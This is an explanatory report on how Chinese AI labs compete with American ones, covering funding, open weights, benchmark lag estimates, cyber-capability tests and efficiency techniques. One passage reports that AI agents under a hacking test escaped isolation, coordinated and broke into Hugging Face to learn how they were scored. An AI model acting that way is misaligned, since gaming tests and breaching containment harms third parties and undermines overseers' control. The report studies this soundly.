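# How Chinese AI labs approach the race with the United States, and how their engineers view warnings of AI catastrophe

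## Background on the laboratories, the race and the warnings

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead among the American companies. About eight Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, trail by months or more, according to their own researchers. Several leaders and employees of the American companies have warned that AI could escape human control and even end humanity. Far fewer such warnings have come from Chinese labs. A *Wall Street Journal* article from September 2026, also carried by Mint (2026), described engineers at top Chinese labs who consider an existential threat a distant concern because the technology is still so immature and their own models trail.

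### The models and the companies that make them

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. That standard rises with every strong release, so a company must keep training new models to stay at the frontier. Training takes *compute*, the amount of calculation available for training or running models, which engineers count in single operations (FLOP) or in chips. Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals, largely because the US government bans the export of the most advanced AI chips to China.

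Training gives a model a long list of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which determine how it turns a request into an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an API, a connection over which other programs send it requests. It can also publish the weights, which makes the model *open-weight* (many writers loosely say "open source"). Anyone with the hardware can then run the model and alter it, and the developer loses much of its control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that a copy running elsewhere does not necessarily include the filters on the company's online service. No ordinary home computer can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes from the Beijing company Moonshot. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes,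 or 1.4 after heavy compression, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*.

Four of the eight main Chinese developers are young companies that depend on outside capital. DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, has raised about 100 billion yuan ahead of a stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023, and its investors include two competitors, Alibaba and Tencent. Its valuation is about US$50 billion, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and MiniMax already trade in Hong Kong. Z.ai lost 1.17 billion Hong Kong dollars in the second quarter on revenue of 551 million, according to the German investor page *Z.AI Aktie* (2026). The other four developers, Alibaba, ByteDance,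 Tencent and Xiaomi, are established technology companies that can pay for models out of much larger businesses. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, plans to invest up to US$70 billion over three years, according to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*.

These companies compete with each other at least as hard as with foreign rivals. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Alvin Graylin argues that Chinese AI is not a state-directed bloc. He writes that Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own machines, while MiniMax earns roughly 70% from API sales abroad. He says the companies also publish their model weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba hoped to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to win over developers. Graylin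 grants that the state can still direct these firms when it sees a critical national interest, and cites its recent push for leading labs to tune their models for Chinese chips before release.

Chinese labs now publish the weights of their top models less freely. In November Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, but promised smaller open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Z.ai intends to publish GLM-5.4 only after it has finished its safety measures, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026). Moonshot did publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a firm that sells the model as a service and bills more than US$20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that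 it may withhold the weights of future models if it cannot show a margin of safety.

The record is thinner for some of the other labs. DeepSeek's regularly updated documentation page (DeepSeek, 2025) lists no new main model after October. The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut* covers a launch on 4 December. ByteDance's newest well-documented language model dates from June and is described in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026), on the news site DoNews. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* includes Tencent's latest model in a round-up of open models. The last firm report on a Xiaomi model is *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), from September. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi may each have released something newer. The eight labs stood as follows in early December 2026.

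| Developer | Owner or funding | Latest leading model (2026) | Weights open? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private; about 100 billion yuan raised before a planned listing | V4-Pro (August); the smaller V4.1-Flash (September, updated 17 October) | Usually; future advanced models only after a risk assessment | The Straits Times, DeepSeek, Exame |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed in Hong Kong; about US$5 billion raised in September | GLM-5.4 (23 November) | Promised after safety work | *Z.AI Aktie*, Mynavi News |
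| Moonshot | HSG, Alibaba, Tencent and others | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Yes, since early November, with licence conditions | wallstreet-online, Metro Libre |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | M4 (4 December) | Unconfirmed | The Standard |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | Alibaba Group | Qwen4-Max (November) | No; smaller versions to follow | The Straits Times |
| ByteDance | ByteDance; up to US$70 billion over three years | Seed 2.1 (June) | No; available in its Doubao products and by API | City News Service, 杨 |
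| Tencent | Tencent | Hunyuan 4, or Hy4 (autumn) | Probably | The Straits Times, PYMNTS |
| Xiaomi | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) | Yes | SiliconANGLE |

### What "race" can mean

At its simplest, the race is to build the best model, and who leads depends on the test. In Moonshot's own comparison, which IT之家 reprints, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.7 to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, but loses 39.4 to 65.8 on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard exam questions.

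Many in Washington and Silicon Valley see the race as a contest to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) first. AGI is AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, uses the term for systems that equal or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters write of systems that think like humans, which describes how the machine works more than what it can do. A company that names AGI as its goal therefore reveals little about how soon it expects to get there.

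This version of the race rests on what Graylin calls the thesis of a decisive strategic advantage, the belief that whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting, possibly permanent, lead. He doubts this, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He argues that AI development has no threshold at which one side becomes all-powerful, and that restrictions on chips have not stopped Chinese models from narrowing the gap. In his view, models are also becoming a cheap commodity, with a new leader almost every month, so the advantage goes to whoever uses AI most widely.

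Believers in the thesis reply that a company's lead of a few months might grow, rather than shrink as past leads have, if *recursive self-improvement* (RSI) took hold there. In RSI, AI systems improve AI systems, and each round makes the next one easier or faster. The history of the bomb and last year's leaderboards can't settle whether RSI would have this effect.

The race can also be for the widest use of AI in the economy, and Chan places most Chinese effort there. He argues that Chinese developers want world-class models but also pursue three other goals. They work on efficiency, getting more out of limited chips and memory. They seek adoption by giving models away and charging for services around them, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models. They also build AI into physical products. ByteDance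 and the phone maker ZTE sell a handset whose assistant operates apps by itself, robotaxi firms are expanding abroad, and several companies are rushing to mass-produce humanoid robots. Chan attributes this pattern partly to necessity, since Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips and less money, and partly to Beijing's "AI Plus" programme, which supports the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and research.

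That describes well where much of the Chinese industry spends its effort, but less well what the leading labs want. Chan himself makes exceptions for DeepSeek's Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and there are now more. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal. According to Mint, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. MiniMax rates its new M4 on tasks that include recursive self-improvement (RSI), coding and chip design. So at least some Chinese labs are now in the race to AGI while still competing in the other races.

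Graylin draws the contrast more sharply, using the stag hunt from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin sees the United States as hunting the stag (superintelligence) by itself while China collects hares (useful AI in factories, hospitals and poorer countries). He argues that the two would do better to spread AI's benefits first and pursue superintelligence jointly later. The analogy assumes that the United States can't build superintelligence alone. Graylin doesn't defend this assumption, and an American lab may well be able to do it without Chinese help. If so, the case for cooperation rests on the danger of superintelligence, which is the subject of the warnings.

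### The warnings and the American events of 2026

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether from people misusing an AI system or from the system's own behaviour. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. These distinctions matter when reading Chinese statements, because an engineer who is unconcerned about extinction may still worry about a model that helps criminals break into a power grid. Chinese officials have also discussed loss of control. In 2025 the country's internet regulator wrote that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control.

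Four events in the United States sharpened the dispute in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that automatically finds security flaws in software. Beijing reacted with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it. Graylin saw the episode as evidence that any lead is brief, because outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos and new benchmarks put OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 on a par with it in cybersecurity.

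Then, between 11 and 13 July, someone broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026), in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, concluded that the culprits were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which it had been testing for hacking ability. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to work out how the test scored them. They had acted together, outside the test, in a way their developer had not asked for, though the result was not a catastrophe.

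In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Coxon said he left because no company can build self-improving AI responsibly unless governments step in or the developers slow down together. He had moved from OpenAI that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he thought its efforts were sincere. Coxon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among more than a thousand people who signed a statement asking governments to create a way to slow self-improving models.

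On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep its curbs on chip exports. These positions can be consistent, since a country with a secure lead can slow down with less risk of losing it. They can also look to a Chinese reader like a request that China stay behind. China's foreign ministry used the word "fearmongering" in its response within two days.

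American opinion is also split. Parekh compared the essays and public remarks of prominent figures in AI and found that nearly all of those at American labs named loss of control as a risk. The two notable exceptions were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who worries more about the concentration of power, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, who thinks the harm comes from talk of doom.

### Kinds of evidence

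What Chinese laboratories think of the race and its risks must be inferred from tests of their models, technical reports, records on chips and money, leaders' statements, surveys, interviews, and the labs' own conduct on safety. Spoken evidence is the hardest to interpret, because people in China face constraints on what they say in public and the government has taken a side on this subject. An engineer who dismisses the warnings is repeating the official line, sincerely or not, and one who shares the fear has a reason to keep quiet. Anonymity helps people speak candidly but makes their claims much harder to check. The *Wall Street Journal* article does not name its engineers, and the researcher it does name on the culture of Chinese labs, Zilan Qian, works at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Even basic business information often comes from anonymous or indirect sources. Moonshot's valuation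 comes from unnamed insiders, and ByteDance's investment plan from local media reports of a closed staff meeting. Americans can speak more freely, but they also have interests at stake, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay.

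## How far Chinese models trail American ones in tests

Most independent tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. A few estimates are as low as two months or as high as nine, mainly because they use different tests. Test scores are easier to check than interviews because outsiders can repeat a test on any open-weight model.

### How to turn scores into months

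The *lag* is the time between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag for an open-weight model by counting the time from when a proprietary model first scored at least as high to the open-weight model's release. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of hard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60 by then, and the calculation can't show how long a Chinese lab would need to reach that score.

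The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a broader measure. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The choice of scale affects how the lag appears to change over time. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* applied the same arithmetic to the ECI and got a curve quite unlike the one drawn from Artificial Analysis scores, in which the lag seemed to collapse at the end.

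Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60 in Epoch's table from May. (Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came later.) Among the leading American models, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.00, and GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored 149.71. The first to reach Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November and scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months.

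That figure is uncertain, because Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.44 to 159.28. At the bottom of the range, GPT-5 would be the first American model to have reached its score, and the lag would be more than eight months. At the top, Kimi K2.6 would have outscored GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released six weeks earlier, and there would be almost no lag. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this, since the other models' ranges are also skewed upwards, which suggests that part of the error shifts all the scores together.

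Small differences in score can also change the measured lag by months. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April with a score of 149.94, a level GPT-5 had passed exactly eight months earlier. Thirteen days later, Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points higher, and the lag fell to five months. An average over many releases is therefore a better measure of the lag than any single release.

### What the independent tests found

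Epoch's average gap is shorter than in either of those two cases. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or 8 ECI points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch is comparing open models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, as long as Chinese labs make the best open models and American labs make the best closed ones. The two comparisons will differ more if more Chinese labs keep their best weights private, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

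The lag is longer on some narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from 60 photographs. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

The most detailed comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with little security training to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models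 of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no defenders. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which must have trailed by more than seven months on this network. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

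The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart in the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI found the same match on its short tasks using different problems, so that result is fairly secure.

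The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, the highest score of any open-weight model tested up to then. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's July assessment, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's hacking-capable model, 57.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* stresses this gap. Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, although the testers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model a way in.

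Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index in September. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi gave its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro 46.3 on the same index, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model in these comparisons went from about 12 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so the two gaps aren't on the same scale. Such changes can affect scores a lot. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, while its stronger successor, GLM-5.3, scored only 45 in September.

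### Z.ai's claim to have matched Mythos

In August Z.ai said it had matched Anthropic's Mythos, according to Mint. If that were true on all tests, Chinese models' lag in hacking would have shrunk to a few months at most.

The model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. *GLM-5.3*, the page where Z.ai offers the model's weights, makes the narrower claim that it has the best score on CyberGym. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that this benchmark tests how well a model can find known security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's model and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

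It is unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai beat. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the 83.8% to Mythos 5, a later version than Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's own table lists the same number under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". If "fallback" means that a weaker model answered whenever Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, the number understates what Anthropic's best system can do.

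Z.ai ran the GLM-5.3 test itself, once and with no time limit. In its notes on CyberGym, it doesn't explain where the American scores came from. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a lead of 0.7 points is about ten tasks, a difference that luck could easily produce. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. This is a legitimate way to build a skill, but it makes a test of that skill a poor guide to the model's other hacking abilities.

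By Z.ai's own numbers, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models in finding flaws but was still far behind in exploiting them, which is a later step in an attack. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, while Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

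The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that Z.ai may have come near Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed Beijing, on one test about four months after it appeared. Anthropic had a newer model by then. Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, but their results for three other models are close: 24.4 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 and 32 for Kimi K3, and 40.0 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

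Outside testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is strong, but not that it equals Mythos. In October, Epoch put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of its index, which combines several hacking tests. That puts the model, released in August, level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos came out. Epoch also found that, given security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users, GLM-5.3 could build working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

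GLM-5.3 comes closer in ordinary software work. The outside testers of FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming projects, ranked it second behind Fable 5, with a "dominance score" of 78% to 88%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 by 1,769 points to 1,743 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office tasks run by Artificial Analysis, which is outside evidence of parity in office work but not in hacking.

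### Why the estimates differ

Many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, in per cent, show how much the choice matters.

| Test | What it covers | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
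| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into attacks | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

On the mathematics and science tests, GLM-5.2 beats Opus 4.8 and comes close to the top score. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scores about half as high as Mythos Preview. The size of the American lead therefore depends on the test used, since the best American model leads by 4% on GPQA and by almost 50% on PortBench.

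The gap on PortBench is wide partly because the test is secret. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to its style even without cheating. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 two months earlier, so the lag would be two months at most. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which implies a lag of more than four months. Difficulty matters too, because ExploitBench is public and still shows a wide gap. In Z.ai's own table, GLM-5.3 is within a point of the best American model on Terminal Bench 2.1 (88.2 to 88.8) but six points behind on the harder version 3.0 (28.3 to 34.6).

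A wider comparison supports the suspicion about public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a May analysis by the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on public tests with results on an entirely separate group of private ones. Both groups showed much the same trend, but the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four-month gap gives eight months, the gap CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The match may be a coincidence, since CAISI also uses public tests.

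According to the same analysis, private tests may exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a badly configured copy can perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running the model on its own servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

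Other test settings, including time limits, also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. For its capability tests, CAISI also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which would have blocked some requests, so it tested stronger systems than most customers get. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the Chinese models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When Z.ai raised the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks and Fable 5 solved 66 more, so the shorter limit would have made them look closer than they are.

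Some estimates leave out the strongest American models. CAISI's comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only publicly available models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which Baptista and Chen describe as a limited-access programme. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, and 36 behind Mythos Preview. Labs in both countries also have unannounced models. If American labs hold theirs back for longer than Chinese labs do, published scores make the lag look shorter than it is.

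Testers also have an interest in the results. When NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". His comment is a reason to read CAISI's choice of tests critically, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and British testers agree with CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. China has the opposite interest. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of only about 3% in October.

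The lowest estimates often mix test results with other signs of success. Graylin wrote in the spring that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. He pointed out that in April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese. But popularity depends heavily on price. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an invented coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The job cost $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Many customers would sensibly choose the cheaper model for such work, even if it were a year behind on harder problems.

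### Whether the lag is shrinking

Reports that China is closing the gap are often based on percentage differences in test scores. In June the best Chinese models scored 6% below the best American ones, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's figure of 3% for October would continue the trend. But the percentage gap shrinks whenever both sides approach the maximum score on a test, even if the Chinese models get there just as late as before. Estimates of the lag in months show a much less clear decline.

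| Date | Tester or writer | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general ability | 3 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, general ability | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
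| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Estimates of the lag can be safely compared over time only if they come from the same tester. Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months to 4, but this means little because a single release can move the lag by 3 months. CAISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 6 between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. AISI's estimate for hacking also fell, from 6–10 months for models of early and mid-2025 to 4–7 months. The lag has probably stayed near half a year, with some real catching up in hacking until the summer. Qian similarly writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put China months behind,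 while commentators kept announcing that it was catching up.

There are signs that the lag has grown since then. Ahmed reports that it may reach nine months, and links this to American limits on chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. More direct evidence comes from hacking tests, where AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps it had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict how soon an open model would match them. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still expected a Chinese equal to Mythos "within months". If it was right that none existed yet, the lag behind Mythos had already reached about eight months and was still growing. But GLM-5.4, Qwen4-Max and MiniMax's M4 all came out in November or December, and outside testers may yet find that one of them matches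 Mythos.

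## What technical reports show about building strong models with less compute

Chinese labs have stayed about half a year behind the American leaders while apparently training on far less compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 10²⁵ operations in its main training phase, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. Much of how the Chinese labs do this is public, because they often publish a long technical report with a major model, and other engineers can copy the methods. The reports contain much less about data, failed attempts and total spending.

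Training has two main phases. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses software tools.

### Running only part of the network

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and the feed-forward part then processes each token by itself. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model splits the feed-forward part into many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs.

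*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 384 of these experts in each layer. Each token uses six of them, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, or about 3%. A dense model of the same size would need 33 times as much calculation but would probably be better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, plus two shared ones. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion.

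Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models save computation but not memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. The router also tends to overload some experts and leave others idle. DeepSeek-V3 corrected this by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed step. For K3, Moonshot calculates the correction directly from the spread of scores, which reacts faster when the load shifts, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* on the blog genaiassembling.

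The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups, and the chips calculate for one group while data for the next is still arriving. This made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek also worked out how fast the connections need to be. Sending a token to an expert moves 3*h* bytes and triggers 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the length of the token's internal representation and *d* is the expert's width. That is 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro. Once a connection can deliver one byte for every 6,144 operations the chip can perform, a faster one brings little benefit. This is useful to a Chinese lab because the Nvidia chips made for China under the first export controls had slower connections.

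### Cheaper attention for long texts

Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. The model also has to store a key (used to look a token up) and a value (its content) for each token. Agents that work for hours produce very long records, which take a lot of compute and memory to process.

DeepSeek alternates two kinds of compressed attention in V4. The milder kind merges the stored entries of every four tokens into one. A lightweight scoring step then picks the 1,024 most relevant merged entries, and the model applies full attention only to those. The stronger kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and applies full attention to all the merged entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text usually matters most. In a million-token text, the model therefore applies full attention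 to about 1,150 entries for each new token in the milder layers and about 7,900 in the stronger ones, instead of a million. The scoring step still processes all 250,000 merged entries, but uses very low-precision arithmetic.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the stored entries that V3.2 needed at that length, although V3.2 already used a form of sparse attention. However, when DeepSeek ran MRCR, a retrieval test made by OpenAI, V4-Pro's accuracy visibly declined beyond 128,000 tokens. It scored 83.5 on the million-token version, against 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6.

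Moonshot chose a different method, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), for K3. The model keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing archive. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that KDA looks up what the summary already holds under a new token's key, compares this with the new value, and writes in only the difference. Old information gradually fades. A summary can't preserve everything exactly, so K3 uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers and keeps full attention in the other 24.

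Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a mechanism closely related to KDA. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from December 2025, restricts attention in most of its layers to the latest 128 tokens, while the remaining layers attend to the full context. At least four Chinese labs have therefore arrived at the same compromise, using attention that requires less compute in most places and broader attention in a few.

### Fewer bits per number

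Computers can store a parameter in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory and makes parameters faster to move, but a 4-bit number can have only 16 different values. To limit the loss of precision, small blocks of parameters share a scale factor, which adjusts those 16 values to cover the block's range.

Rounding a finished model this coarsely can make it worse, so DeepSeek and Moonshot both use *quantization-aware training*. In DeepSeek's version, the training system keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each parameter but calculates with a version rounded to 4 bits. It then applies the resulting corrections to the precise copy, so the model learns parameters that still work after rounding. DeepSeek does this in post-training for V4's experts and for the scoring step in its attention. Moonshot does it from the start of K3's post-training.

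4-bit parameters mainly save memory, since they take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient at it.

### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

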